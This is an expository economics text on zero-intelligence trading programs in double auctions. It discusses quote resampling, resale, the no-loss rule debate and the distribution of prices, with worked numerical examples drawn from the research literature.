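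Price ceilings can test whether extramarginal traders matter. In standard theory, a ceiling above the equilibrium price should change nothing, but it can affect which random traders make a deal. If the eight-trader market rejects any quote above 70, the buyer at 100 can no longer bid above that price. When both buyers make valid bids, the buyer at 50 then wins 36 percent of the time instead of 25. The ceiling also excludes the seller at 85, who can no longer displace a cheaper seller or sell to a displaced buyer at 90 or 100. Some of these effects raise efficiency and others lower it.

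In experiments with people, price ceilings just above equilibrium lowered prices at first and left efficiency close to 100 percent. The experimenters suspected that sellers were lowering their opening asks and that buyers were bidding less in response. Gode and Sunder repeated the test with random programs that did not take the ceiling into account. With an equilibrium price of 46.5 and a ceiling of 47, the average price fell from 46.5 to 45.01, and efficiency hardly changed. The programs reproduced five of the seven effects seen in people, but not the two that depended on differences in bargaining ability and on memories of an earlier ceiling.

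A shortage of extramarginal traders cannot fully explain the high efficiency, however. Sunder and Tan's buyers had values from 800 down to 230, in steps of 30, and their sellers had costs from 200 up to 770. Only about half of these traders belonged in the efficient allocation, which had a surplus of 3,300. The rules would have allowed all 20 buyers to trade, the one at 800 with the seller at 770, the one at 770 with the seller at 740 and so on. Each pair would have gained 30, for a total surplus of 600 and an efficiency of 18 percent. When the market applied its rules without errors, the random programs averaged 96.8 percent. Values and costs were evenly spaced, so the extramarginal traders who could have greatly reduced the surplus seldom won a trade, and most of the extramarginal traders who did win were close to the margin. The programs also shared up to 10,000 turns to quote, so a bid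 or ask that failed to produce a trade made almost no difference.

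## Why traders need repeated chances to quote

A market with one buyer and one seller shows how much random traders gain from being able to quote again when a bid or ask fails.

The buyer values a unit at 1 and the seller can supply it at a cost of 0. In each round, both quote at random between 0 and 1. They trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask, and otherwise both quotes lapse and they draw new ones. The bid is equally likely to be above or below the ask, so they agree in half of all rounds. The chance that they have traded within k rounds is

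1 − (1/2)^k.

The trade creates the entire surplus, so the probability that it has happened is also the market's expected efficiency. This rises from 50 percent after one round to 75 percent after two, 97 percent after five and 99.9 percent after ten, even though the quotes get no better from round to round.

Agreement takes longer when the buyer's value is closer to the seller's cost. With prices between 0 and 1, a buyer with value v and a seller with cost c agree in any one round with probability

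(v − c)² / (2v(1 − c)).

A trade requires both quotes to land between c and v, and even then the bid is higher only half the time. The chance of a trade in each round depends on the square of the gap between c and v, so trades with a small surplus are very slow to happen. In the eight-trader market, where asks are capped at 200, the buyer at 100 and the seller at 30 would have a better than even chance of trading within five rounds if they were alone. The buyer at 70 and the seller at 65 would need about 524 rounds for an even chance. But their trade is worth only 5, while the other is worth 70, so a market that closes early tends to miss the least valuable trades.

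Both sides need to quote again. If the buyer's first bid stands and only the seller tries again, the chance of a trade within k asks is k/(k + 1), which is 91 percent after ten asks, compared with 99.9 percent when both sides make new quotes. The difference comes from sessions that start with a very low bid. If the bid is 0.02, only one ask in 50 will meet it.

### When old quotes stay in place

In Gode and Sunder's auction, each trade cancelled all open quotes. They described this rule as one of three choices that simplified the auction. It gave every trader who had quoted without success a new random quote, which is called resampling. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, tested how much the result depended on resampling.

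The experiment used ZI-C programs with one unit each. Each program had an equal chance of being a buyer or a seller, and a value or cost drawn at random between 0 and 1. The programs waited in a queue and quoted one at a time, and the session ended when the queue was empty. With full resampling, each trade cleared the order book, the list of open quotes, and sent everyone who had not yet traded back to the queue. Without resampling, each program quoted once, and its quote stood until someone accepted it or the session ended.

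With 200 traders and 500 runs of each version, mean efficiency was 91.0 percent with resampling and 49.7 percent without it. The worst run with resampling was more efficient than the best run without it.

| Traders | Mean efficiency with resampling (range) | Mean efficiency without resampling (range) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 73.5% (5.3–100%) | 44.1% (0–93.3%) |
| 200 | 91.0% (75.9–97.8%) | 49.7% (24.6–68.4%) |
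| 1,000 | 94.9% (91.1–97.1%) | 51.7% (40.5–60.9%) |

Adding traders helped a great deal when traders could resample their quotes, but only a little when they could not. Half of the buyers have values above 0.5, but on a single random draw only about 15 percent of all buyers bid that much. Likewise, half of the sellers have costs below 0.5, but only about 15 percent of all sellers ask that little. Adding traders does not change these percentages, so most of the traders who ought to trade still make quotes that few others can accept.

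In the market of 200 without resampling, 49.5 percent of the possible surplus was lost to trades that never happened and only 0.8 percent to displacement. Resampling cut the loss from missed trades to 5.5 percent but raised the loss from displacement to 3.5 percent. When old quotes stay, the best bid and the best ask are closer together (0.15 apart on average, against 0.33 with resampling), which makes it harder for an extramarginal trader to get a deal. Resampling removes that obstacle by clearing the book after every trade.

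The comparison changes two things, because programs whose quotes stayed in the book also got only one turn. The damage seems to come from the single turn, since old quotes on their own reduced displacement. Many real exchanges keep unfilled orders, but a trader there can cancel an order and post another. Ladley describes simulations by Bollerslev and Domowitz (1993) in which random traders used order books that held between one and six quotes. Larger books made prices less volatile and trades faster.

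The 91.0 percent in LiCalzi and colleagues' simulation is only a loose match for the 1993 result, although they regard it as a match. The loss of 9 percent is about seven times the 1.3 percent that Gode and Sunder's ZI-C programs lost. The markets differed in several ways, including the number of traders and the spread of values and costs. The 1993 market also started a new queue whenever everyone had quoted without a trade, and kept doing so for 30 seconds, so its programs had even more chances to quote. Missed trades were the larger part of the loss in the later simulation.

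### How much resampling is enough

Traders may dislike a rule that makes them keep replacing cancelled quotes. With full resampling and 200 traders, the market cancelled about 18 quotes for every completed trade. LiCalzi and colleagues therefore looked for rules that would cancel fewer quotes, or better-chosen ones, without losing efficiency.

One rule cleared the book with probability π after each trade, so π = 0 means no resampling and π = 1 means full resampling. With 200 traders, mean efficiency was above 90 percent whenever π was 0.7 or higher. With 1,000 traders, a π of 0.2 was enough for 93 percent. Only the market of 40 traders was most efficient with full resampling. More trades take place in a larger market, so even a rule that seldom clears the book gives most traders several chances to quote.

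The other rule cancelled only the quotes that were far from the latest price. After a trade at price p, it kept quotes between

γp and γp + (1 − γ),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the market's designer chooses. If γ is 0.85 and the last trade was at 0.50, the market keeps quotes from 0.425 to 0.575 and asks everyone else to quote again. Extreme quotes, which are unlikely to lead to a trade, go back for another draw, and competitive ones stay to protect against displacement. With 200 traders, mean efficiency peaked at 92.3 percent, slightly above the 91.1 percent peak for random clearing.

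The price band made more difference to how traders shared the surplus. LiCalzi and colleagues measured how much of their equilibrium profit traders got, ignoring anything they earned beyond it. In the market of 200, traders got 43 percent without resampling and 71 percent with full resampling, which discards every quote after every trade. They got 72 percent under the best random-clearing rule and 77 percent under the best price band. So full resampling is neither necessary for efficiency nor the best rule for traders.

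*Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* (LiCalzi and Pellizzari, 2008) compared random traders with traders that learn. Learning raised efficiency sharply when traders had only one turn to quote, but lowered it slightly when resampling gave them repeated turns. A trader with many turns can waste most of them and still trade, so quoting well matters more when there is only one. Gode and Sunder's conclusion that human abilities have at most a second-order effect may therefore not hold in markets that give traders only one turn.

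LiCalzi and Pellizzari also found that, with or without resampling, the continuous double auction was more efficient than other markets in which traders quote in sequence. Its rules therefore improve efficiency somewhat in either case, but without resampling, those rules and the no-loss rule together were not enough to make the market highly efficient.

### Letting traders resell

New quotes can rescue a trade that has not happened yet, but only resale can undo displacement.

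Suppose the eight traders can buy and resell under the no-loss rule as often as they like, each holding at most one unit. A seller's cost counts as the value they place on a unit, and no holder will accept less than their value. Every trade then moves a unit to someone who values it at least as much. As long as someone without a unit values one more than someone who holds one, random quotes have some chance of leading those two to trade. The total value cannot keep rising forever, because there are only 70 ways to divide four units among eight people. It stops rising only when the four people who value the units most have them, which is the allocation with a surplus of 120.

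A buyer who values the unit at 50 and has displaced a buyer who values it at 70 would not quickly resell it to that buyer. If the two were alone, with asks up to 200, they would agree in about 2 percent of rounds and need about 36 rounds for an even chance of trading. But given enough time, efficiency is certain to reach 100 percent.

Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter (1975), in *A Stochastic Decentralized Resource Allocation Process*, proved a far more general version of this result 18 years before Gode and Sunder's experiment. Their economies can have many goods and can include production as well as exchange. Participants repeatedly make random bids, but only for trades that would leave them at least as well off. If the bids are compatible, the trade goes ahead and bidding continues from the new holdings; otherwise, they bid again from the same holdings. With probability one, this process leads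 to a Pareto optimal allocation, meaning nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

The central step of the proof resembles the market of one buyer and one seller. However close to optimal we want the allocation to be, there is some positive probability q of getting that close in a single round, and q is the same wherever the process currently stands. The chance of not getting there within k rounds is therefore at most

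(1 − q)^k,

which shrinks toward zero as k grows. The proof does not require q to be large, and the theorem is silent on how long anyone would have to wait.

For goods that people can divide into any amount, the main conditions are as follows:

- One participant's trades and consumption do not directly affect anyone else, so there are no externalities such as pollution.
- Resources are limited, and preferences are continuous, so a tiny change in someone's holdings never causes a sudden jump in how well off they are.
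- Whenever a Pareto optimal allocation is better than the current one, there is another allocation close to it that every consumer strictly prefers to the current one.
- The random bids have a real chance of landing on such improvements.

In ordinary exchange, the third condition holds if preferences are continuous and everyone always wants more of every good. The theorem holds without several assumptions of the standard theory of competitive markets. For example, it allows increasing returns to scale, and a related result covers goods that come only in whole units. Random trading can therefore reach an optimal allocation in some economies where the usual price mechanism fails.

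Hurwicz and colleagues also give an example in which the process gets stuck. There are two traders and two goods, and neither trader starts with any of the second good. The best outcome is for the first trader to hand over half a unit of the first good. That trader can give up some of the first good only in a trade that involves exactly none of the second. Random bids cover a two-dimensional range of trades, and the permitted ones lie on a line within it, so the probability of hitting one is zero. Repeated bidding doesn't help, because the probability of missing k times in a row is (1 − 0)^k, which equals 1 for any k.

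LiCalzi and colleagues cite the 1975 theorem as their reason for forbidding resale. If random traders could retrade without limit, every version of the market would eventually be efficient, leaving no difference in efficiency to compare. Gode and Sunder's traders could not resell either, so their result adds to the theorem by showing that random trading can be highly efficient even when every mistake is permanent.

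### Exchanging two goods

In the 1993 market, the experimenters fixed each unit's value or cost in advance. In most of life, how much a person wants something depends on how much of it, and of other things, they already have. Gode, Spear and Sunder (2004), in *Convergence of Double Auctions to Pareto Optimal Allocations in the Edgeworth Box*, put random traders in an economy of that kind, with two goods, X and Y, and two groups of traders with different tastes. Everyone could buy or sell X in exchange for Y, and could later reverse a trade.

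The programs chose at random among small trades that would leave them better off. Each trade was a fixed step of 0.02, on a scale where the total supply of each good is 1. Trading continued until no step could benefit both sides or the simulation reached 2,000 iterations. In all four economies, trading ended within half a step, or 0.01, of the contract curve, the set of all Pareto optimal allocations.

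Over 100 runs of each economy, however, the final allocations clustered around a point on the contract curve other than the competitive equilibrium. The first economy shows why. One group started with 0.8 of X and 0.1 of Y. By the paper's formulas, the equilibrium price of a unit of X was 1.46 units of Y, at which this group would have ended with about 0.35 of X and 0.76 of Y. But before any trading, its members would gain by selling a little X at any price above 0.08, and the other group would gain by buying at any price up to 18. The programs drew their quotes as angles on a graph of the two goods, and the angle halfway between those two prices corresponds to a price of about 1.03. So the group selling X started by selling below the equilibrium price. Prices rose during trading and ended near equilibrium, but the early sellers had already given up part of their gains.

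Having the programs draw angles instead of prices was an arbitrary choice. If they had drawn prices, early trades would have taken place at other prices, and the final gains would probably have been divided differently. Random trading would still have ended at or near the contract curve, where outcomes are efficient.

Gode and colleagues also ran one session with 28 people, who walked around a room to find partners instead of using a double auction. The average holdings ended fairly close to the contract curve. One group reached 93 percent of the utility, or satisfaction, it would have had in competitive equilibrium, and the other reached 110 percent. The average price was 0.64, compared with an equilibrium price of 0.49. One person ended up worse off than at the start, which the programs' rules would have prevented. Because this was a single session under different trading rules, it is weak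 evidence about how people and programs compare.

### Linked markets and unsold stock

Goods often pass through several markets on their way from producer to consumer. Bosch-Domènech and Sunder (2000), in *Tracking the Invisible Hand*, simulated economies in which arbitrageurs connected such markets by buying in one and selling in another. In these simulations, prices could reach competitive equilibrium throughout the economy without anyone optimizing.

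The result was weaker when arbitrageurs could speculate. Prices still converged to equilibrium, but, as Bosch-Domènech and Sunder report, efficiency fell.

A version of the eight-trader market shows how both can happen. Suppose the buyers and sellers are in separate rooms and an arbitrageur carries units between them. The arbitrageur buys three units at 67 from the three sellers with the lowest costs, sells two of them at 68 to the buyers who value them at 100 and 90, and still has the third when the market closes. Every price is within the equilibrium range of 65 to 70. But if the leftover unit is worthless, the surplus is (100 + 90) − (30 + 45 + 65) = 50, and efficiency is 42 percent. Without the third purchase, efficiency would have been 96 percent.

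If the arbitrageur could buy only when a buyer was waiting to pay at least as much, each unit would still go from a seller to a buyer who valued it at more than it cost. Once the arbitrageur can hold stock, each purchase is a bet on a later sale. A limit on bids no longer rules out a loss, because nobody knows for certain what the unit will sell for. More time to trade would help the arbitrageur find the buyer at 70, but if the unit is still unsold when the market closes, the loss is final.

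### What repetition depends on

Repetition works in these models because traders lose nothing by waiting and the possible gains remain in the next round. If values change while traders are still looking for a match, an allocation that was improving may no longer be the right one. Prices also need some stability to reach equilibrium. They can remain far from it when new traders keep replacing those who leave, as Rasooly found in experiments reported in *Competitive equilibrium and the double auction*.

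The benefit of repetition also depends on the no-loss rule. Suppose ZI-U programs could retrade without limit in the eight-trader market. Their quotes would have nothing to do with their values, so the four units would circulate at random, and at any moment each of the eight traders would be equally likely to hold one. The values and costs of all eight add up to 535, so the four units would be worth an average total of 267.5 to the traders holding them. They were worth a total of 225 to the original sellers, which leaves an average surplus of 42.5 out of a possible 120.

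| Traders, given enough time | No resale | Unlimited resale |
|---|---|---|
| ZI-U programs | 71% | 35% on average |
| ZI-C programs | Between 71% and 100% | 100% |

Resale halves the efficiency of the programs that can trade at a loss, because it gives them more chances to undo good trades. Under the no-loss rule, resale can only improve the allocation.

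## Whether the no-loss rule belongs to the market or to the trader

Without the no-loss rule, random traders waste much of the surplus, and extra chances to trade can increase the waste. Gode and Sunder treated the rule as part of the market, which let them attribute the efficiency of trading under it to the market. If the rule instead belongs to the traders, they had some rationality, and the experiment is weaker evidence that a rational whole can have non-rational parts.

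### What a budget constraint would allow

Gode and Sunder had a practical reason for the rule. Gjerstad and Shachat (2002), in *The Edgeworth exchange formulation of bargaining models and market experiments*, quote them as writing that traders who made losing trades "would not have been able to settle their accounts." Real exchanges need some rule of this kind, since a seller goes unpaid when the buyer cannot pay.

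Gjerstad and Shachat reply that the no-loss rule goes much further than that. They developed the argument in a 2007 working paper, which they later revised. Call a buyer's money M, her bid b and her value v. A budget constraint requires

b ≤ M.

The no-loss rule requires b ≤ v. A budget constraint guarantees this only if the buyer never has more money than the unit is worth to her, so that

b ≤ M ≤ v.

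A market organizer has good reason to enforce b ≤ M, but no reason to care whether M ≤ v and no way to find out. Gjerstad and Shachat point out that enforcing M ≤ v would mean questioning buyers about their values, searching them for extra cash and confiscating it. Even then, a buyer could get around the rule by lying about her value.

One buyer in the eight-trader market values a unit at 70. If she has 200 in cash, a budget check lets her bid 120 because she can pay it. If the seller with a cost of 85 accepts, the buyer loses 50 and the market loses 15 of surplus. The table compares the two limits for her.

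| Her cash | Highest bid under a budget check | Highest bid under the no-loss rule |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 70 |
| 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 40 | 40 | 70, though she could not pay it |

A random program with 200 in cash that faces only a budget check can bid anything up to 200, so it is a ZI-U buyer. A budget check doesn't restrict sellers either. Gjerstad and Shachat note in the 2002 paper that a seller who already has the unit can hand it over at any price. So the 1993 experiment had in effect already tested an ordinary budget check with well-funded buyers, and the result was the ZI-U average of 78.3 percent.

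A budget check also ranks buyers by wealth. Suppose the buyer who values the good at 100 has only 60 in cash, and the buyer who values it at 50 has 200. If both bid at random up to the limit of their cash, the second buyer bids higher 85 percent of the time. Under the no-loss rule, if both have enough cash, that figure is 25 percent. Price priority under a budget check usually favors the buyer who values the good less, because bids depend on cash rather than value.

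Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, suggests that the confusing label came from Gary Becker's work on random consumers. Becker's consumers faced a true budget constraint, which a shopkeeper can enforce without knowing what anyone likes. Gode and Sunder kept Becker's term but applied it to a limit that depends on the buyer's preferences.

Later models have given nearly random traders a real cash limit. Duffy and Ünver (2003), in *Asset Price Bubbles and Crashes with Near-Zero-Intelligence Traders*, simulated trade in an asset that pays dividends for a fixed number of periods, so its value falls over time. According to Ladley, each trader had a money account instead of a value or cost, and could trade as long as the balance did not fall below zero. Prices rose above what the asset was worth and then crashed, as they often do when people trade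 in the same experiment. The cash limit did not stop traders from overpaying, though it did not cause the bubbles by itself, because the model had other new features, including quotes partly anchored to a reference price.

### Buyers of several units

The budget interpretation is harder to defend when a buyer wants more than one unit. Gjerstad and Shachat say her budget would then naturally be the sum of her values. In the 2002 paper, they describe a buyer who values four units at 8, 6, 4 and 2 and has the sum of those values, 20, in cash.

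If her only limit is the 20 she has to spend, she can pay 15 for a first unit worth 8 to her. She loses 7 and has 5 left, so she can no longer bid the full 6 that the second unit is worth to her. To prevent the loss, the market has to cap each bid at the unit's value to her, which doesn't depend on how much money she has.

Gjerstad and Shachat present this as a problem for an extension of the model and describe the original traders as having one unit each. But traders in the 1993 experiment could have several units, each with its own limit, so the objection applies to the experiment itself.

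### Individual rationality and maximization

Gjerstad and Shachat call the no-loss rule individual rationality. They use the definition of the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in which an individually rational agent attempts only trades that do not lower its utility.

To see why the label fits, let a buyer's utility be her money plus the value of any unit she holds. She starts with M. After buying a unit at price p, she has M − p + v. She is no worse off if

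M − p + v ≥ M,

which simplifies to p ≤ v. Her money drops out of the condition, so the no-loss rule concerns what she wants and not what she can afford.

Tubaro agrees that the rule is not a budget constraint, but objects to how Gjerstad and Shachat reach that conclusion. They construct utility functions that would produce the experiment's supply and demand if traders maximized, which seems to assume the rationality in question. The objection does little to weaken the conclusion, because the inequality above only compares the buyer's position before and after a trade and does not assume that the buyer maximizes.

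Tubaro more usefully points out that economists once took this modest kind of rationality for granted. Jules Dupuit, a French engineer who wrote about tolls and public works in the 1840s, described consumers who never pay more for a thing than they think it is worth, but who do not necessarily look for the best deal. His demand curve showed the most that people would pay, and any lower price left them better off.

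Avoiding losses is far from maximizing profit. Suppose a seller will accept any bid of 40 or more, and the buyer whose value is 70 knows it. A maximizer bids 40 and gains 30. A ZI-C program picks a whole number from 1 to 70 at random, so it bids too little 56 percent of the time. When it bids enough, it gains 15 on average, so its expected gain per turn is about 6.6. A buyer who refused every offer would also be individually rational but would gain nothing.

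Gjerstad and Shachat go too far when they say that ZI-C traders seek profits. A ZI-C trader never accepts a loss, but it does nothing to get a large gain instead of a small one.

They also conclude that individual rationality is both necessary and sufficient for a Pareto optimal allocation, but in general it is neither. LiCalzi and Pellizzari found that it was not sufficient for efficiency once traders could no longer resample their quotes. The 2002 paper itself contains two counterexamples. The first is displacement without resale. In the second, no price for a single unit suits both traders, but both would gain if the seller could sell two units together, a deal that random traders in a single-unit auction would never make.

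Individual rationality is not always necessary either. Without the buyer at 50 and the seller at 85, every remaining buyer in the eight-trader market values a unit at more than it costs any remaining seller. With enough time, ZI-U programs would make all three trades and capture the full 120, even if some lost money to their trading partners.

A narrower but still important claim survives. In the markets that Gode and Sunder studied, the auction made random traders highly efficient only when the traders also refused to trade at a loss.

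### Sunder's reply

Sunder's 2022 paper contains an answer to Gjerstad and Shachat, though it doesn't cite them. Sunder accepts the term "individual rationality" for the no-loss condition, but argues that the condition falls far short of maximization and is "so weak as to be almost indistinguishable" from the budget or settlement constraints that markets impose. Adam Smith's conclusion is then more general than economists had thought, because a very weak pursuit of self-interest can be enough for it to hold.

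He is right that the condition is weak, since a trader only needs to compare two numbers. The comparison with settlement rules is harder to defend, but it works when traders have no money, because any loss then makes them insolvent. Suppose a laboratory buyer starts with no money, buys on credit, and receives the unit's value from the experimenter afterwards. If she pays 120 for a unit worth 70, she owes 50 that she doesn't have. A seller with no money who has to spend 65 to make a unit, and sells it for 60, is 5 short.

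The no-loss rule and a requirement that traders settle their accounts differ as soon as someone makes a profit. If a buyer values her first unit at 100 and her second at 70, and gets the first for 60, she makes a profit of 40. She could then pay up to 110 for the second unit and still settle her account, but the no-loss rule would limit her to 70. Tubaro describes an auction experiment by Kagel, Harstad and Levin (1987) that used a rule much closer to true settlement. Each person started with a balance, which rose with gains and fell with losses, and could keep bidding, even after losing money on a purchase, until the balance reached zero.

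Gode and Sunder also offered a broader defense in their 1997 paper, which Tubaro quotes. They described market rules as the product of many people's rational choices over a long time. Good rules can then protect less rational traders: "if the trading rules are 'smart', the traders need not be." This is plausible for price priority. Whoever wrote that rule had to understand something about auctions, but a clerk or a computer can now apply it by comparing two bids.

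In their 1997 paper, Gode and Sunder set out to explain efficiency by rules that are externally observable. By that standard, the no-loss rule is not a market rule in the way that price priority is. If an exchange lets a bid of 35 go ahead of a bid of 40, anyone watching can see the violation. But a buyer who bids 120 breaks the no-loss rule if they value the unit at 70 and not if they value it at 150, and an outsider cannot see the buyer's valuation.

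This problem is hard to see in the laboratory because the experimenters assign the values, so their software can block a losing bid. Tubaro compares the experimenters to a central authority with perfect information, which ordinary double auctions do not have. Sunder himself also assumes that traders have the judgment to avoid losses, so following the rule depends partly on them.

### What random traders can isolate

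Ladley explains that random-trader models help separate the effects of traders' strategies from the effects of the market's rules. If an effect appears when traders have no strategy, it does not require strategy. The market's rules alone cannot explain an effect that people produce and random traders do not. The models are therefore a useful baseline even if nobody trades at random.

Ladley distinguishes Gode and Sunder's argument from the idea that real traders' strategies cancel out in a large crowd, leaving something close to random behavior. Their argument doesn't depend on that idea, which he rejects because strategies interact and can move a whole market, as they do in bubbles.

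The subtraction works only if researchers know which parts of the traders' behavior remain. Sunder's *Markets as Artifacts* quotes the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon as saying that one can simulate a system without an adequate theory of its components, and that such a theory might even be irrelevant. The 1993 experiment supports a limited version of this claim. An observer can ignore nearly everything about how the traders choose their quotes, but not whether they refuse losses, which changed average efficiency by about 20 points.

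John Duffy, whom Tubaro quotes, values the method for finding "the minimal, necessary restrictions on directed random search" that achieve a given outcome. On that view, the no-loss rule is one of the restrictions the experiment found, and calling it a market rule adds nothing to that finding.

The dispute leaves much of the research on random traders unaffected. LiCalzi and colleagues use random traders as a rough common standard for comparing market designs. Their traders obeyed the no-loss rule both with and without resampling, so the difference in results came from how the market handled quotes. The same reasoning applies to comparisons of auctions with and without price priority. The dispute does matter for the comparison between ZI-U and ZI-C, because only the no-loss rule changed between them.

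### What a ZI-C trader has and lacks

| Feature | Does a ZI-C trader have it? |
|---|---|
| A correct value or cost for the current unit | Yes |
| A veto on any trade at a loss | Yes |
| Units ranked from best to worst | Yes, if it has several |
| Memory of past prices | No |
| Forecasts of what others will accept | No |
| A preference for larger gains over smaller ones | No |
| The ability to revise its value | No |

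The correct value is easy to overlook because the experimenter supplies it. If the buyer at 50 mistakenly thought a unit was worth 90 to her, she would not veto a purchase from the seller at 85, and the market would lose 35. Outside the laboratory, working out a value can take thought. Tubaro cites Alfred Marshall's example of tea, which people will pay more for when the coffee harvest fails. A program that draws bids from a fixed range looks simple partly because someone else has already set the range, and nothing happens during trading that should change it.

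Tubaro thinks that ranking units also takes some rationality. In one of Dupuit's examples, a household would pay 50 francs a hectoliter (100 liters) for the water it uses first, for personal needs, then 20 for water to scrub the house and only 1 for water to fill a fountain. Someone who filled the fountain first would not fit the model. Ranking matters less to the main result than the veto does, because Gode and Sunder also got high efficiency when each trader had only one unit and so had nothing to rank.

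Even with these advantages, a ZI-C trader's choices don't fit a single goal. The buyer at 70 might bid 30 when the best ask is 40, and miss a gain of 30. A moment later she might bid 65 when the best ask is 60, and gain 10. She has no memory or forecast that could justify turning down the better price.

A ZI-C trader is therefore non-rational in the sense that it does not optimize, learn or plan. Its bids and offers still take account of its own interests, because they are limited by what a unit is worth to it, so it never trades at a loss. ZI-U traders are non-rational in the stronger sense of acting without regard to their own interests, and their markets were much less efficient.

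### Moving the veto into the rules

One could build the same market by moving the no-loss rule out of the trader and into a separate filter. A ZI-U program would generate bids from 1 to 200, and the filter would reject any bid above the buyer's value. For the buyer whose value is 70, it would reject 65 percent of bids. If the program draws again at once after each rejection, the accepted bids are spread evenly from 1 to 70, just as a ZI-C program's are. No one could tell from a record of bids, asks and trades which design produced it.

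The designs differ in who needs which information. A central filter for the whole eight-trader market would need all four buyers' values and all four sellers' costs. Anyone with that information could pick the six intramarginal traders directly and skip the auction. Relying on such a filter would therefore assume away Hayek's problem of scattered information.

Separate filters avoid this. A company might give its purchasing agent a price limit and refuse to honor any order above it. The company needs to know only its own value, and the agent can be as careless as a ZI-U program. With a filter like this for every trader, it is fair to say that non-rational components make up an efficient market. But the rules of that market now include an accurate private veto for each participant, which is far more than a double auction requires.

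It also matters whether the veto is part of the trader when that trader is replaced, because a faulty replacement may not have it. An external filter keeps blocking losses whatever the new trader does, provided the filter has the right value. If its value for a buyer is too high, some losing trades will still get through. A filter can also only reject quotes, so if the new trader always bids 1, every bid passes and the trader never buys anything.

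## Why prices do not settle when traders are random

A market of ZI-C programs can allocate every unit correctly while its prices vary widely and average far from equilibrium. Suppose 10 buyers each value a unit at 100, 20 sellers each have a cost of 50, and the computer is equally likely to pick a buyer or a seller to quote next. The equilibrium price is 50, because at any higher price ten sellers would find no buyer and could gain by asking for less. ZI-C sellers don't lower their asks in response. Given enough time, all ten buyers get a unit, each trade creates a surplus of 50, and efficiency is 100 percent. But each trade can take place at any price from 50 to 100, and the tenth price is no easier to predict than the first.

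### Predicting the average price

Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that when supply and demand are asymmetric, the average price in a ZI-C market can differ significantly from equilibrium. They also showed that the size of the gap can be predicted from probability theory before running a simulation. They argued that Gode and Sunder had found prices close to equilibrium because of the markets Gode and Sunder chose.

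In the lecture *Market-Based Systems*, Cliff (2008) explains the argument with two graphs, one of how often sellers ask each price and one of how often buyers bid it. A trade needs a price that both sides can reach, so trades should fall where the graphs overlap. The average price will be close to equilibrium if the overlap is symmetric around the equilibrium price, and somewhere else if it is lopsided.

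In the market above, bids are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and asks from 50 to the usual ceiling of 200. The graphs overlap between 50 and 100, and both are flat there. The argument therefore implies that all prices in that range are equally likely and average 75, although the equilibrium price is 50.

*Zero-Intelligence Agents in Prediction Markets* (Othman, 2008) gives a counterexample showing that the overlap is not quite the right calculation. In a large pool of ZI-C traders with prices between 0 and 1, four sevenths of the buyers value a unit at 1, two sevenths at 0.5 and one seventh at 0.25. The sellers' costs are 0, 0.5 and 0.75, in the same proportions. The overlap of the two graphs is again flat, so by that calculation a quarter of all trades should be at or below 0.25, but only a fifth were in a simulation of more than 10 million trades.

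Othman examined millions of simulated trades and found a formula that fits them:

F_T = F_A / (F_A + 1 − F_B),

where F_T is the share of trades at or below a given price, F_A is the share of asks at or below it, and F_B is the share of bids at or below it.

This works because, for any price p, the next trade depends on which comes first, an ask at or below p or a bid above p. If the ask comes first, every bid so far has been at or below p, so the next trade takes place either at one of those bids or at an ask no higher than p. If the bid comes first, the same reasoning shows that the next trade must be above p. F_T is therefore the chance that the ask comes first. For p = 0.25 in Othman's market, one ask in seven is low enough and four bids in seven are high enough, which gives 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent.

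| Price | Trades at or below it, from the overlap | From Othman's formula | In the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 80% | 80% |

For the market of ten buyers and 20 sellers, the formula becomes

F_T(p) = 2(p − 50) / (200 − p),

and the average price comes out at 78.4 instead of 75. The buyers, who would keep the whole surplus in equilibrium, get only 43 percent of it. People did much better in Smith's fourth test, a market of similar shape, where every trade was soon at the equilibrium price once he paid real money.

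Othman seems to go too far in claiming that the correction defeats Cliff and Bruten's charge that Gode and Sunder's markets were bound to produce near-equilibrium prices. Othman's reason is that the true distribution of prices is too complicated to support the charge. But Othman accepts that average prices in a ZI-C market can be far from equilibrium, and the new formula predicts those averages from the distributions of quotes, as Cliff and Bruten said was possible. The formula also supports their point about symmetry. If values, costs and the range of permitted quotes are symmetric around the equilibrium price, an ask below that price is as likely as a bid above it. Half the trades then fall on each side, so the average price is the equilibrium price even if no trader is looking for it.

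### Why prices narrow and then spread again

Besides their claim about average prices, Gode and Sunder found that ZI-C prices moved closer to equilibrium during each trading period. *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand* (Brewer, Huang and colleagues, 1999) traces this to the order in which traders leave the market.

In one of their markets, the six intramarginal buyers have values of 140, 125, 110, 95, 80 and 65, and the six intramarginal sellers have costs of 30, 35, 40, 45, 50 and 55. The equilibrium price is between 55 and 60. Suppose the buyer with the highest value always trades with the seller with the lowest cost, and then both leave. The first pair can agree on any price from 30 to 140, the second on any price from 35 to 125, and the sixth only on a price from 55 to 65. Prices must end near equilibrium because the traders who could have agreed on other prices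 have already left. Economists call this sequence a Marshallian path, after Alfred Marshall.

ZI-C programs follow the path only roughly. At any moment, the remaining buyer with the highest value and the remaining seller with the lowest cost are the most likely pair to trade, but other pairs often trade first. This part of the model resembles what people do. Ladley describes an experiment in which Cason and Friedman (1996) compared three theories of the double auction with the behavior of students. The random-trader model explained the order of trades well, though none of the three adequately explained how prices formed.

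Brewer and colleagues simulated 1,000 periods of this market. The average price was 67.0 over all trades, with a standard deviation of 23, and 52.6 over the last trade of each period, with a standard deviation of 12. The spread narrowed, but prices were still widely scattered at the close, and many of the last trades were in the 40s, well below equilibrium. The programs also made about seven trades per period instead of six, so extramarginal traders were regularly taking part.

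When the next period starts, the buyer at 140 and the seller at 30 are back, and the first price can again be anywhere between 30 and 140.

Gjerstad and Shachat measured the spread of prices within a period for three kinds of trader in a standard laboratory market. The median standard deviation was 8.53 over 150 periods with ZI-C programs, 1.74 with programs that learn from recent trades which prices others will accept, and 1.70 with people. The median for people excludes their first five periods, so they had had time to learn. Excluding early periods would not have lowered the ZI-C median, because the hundredth period with ZI-C programs is statistically the same as the first.

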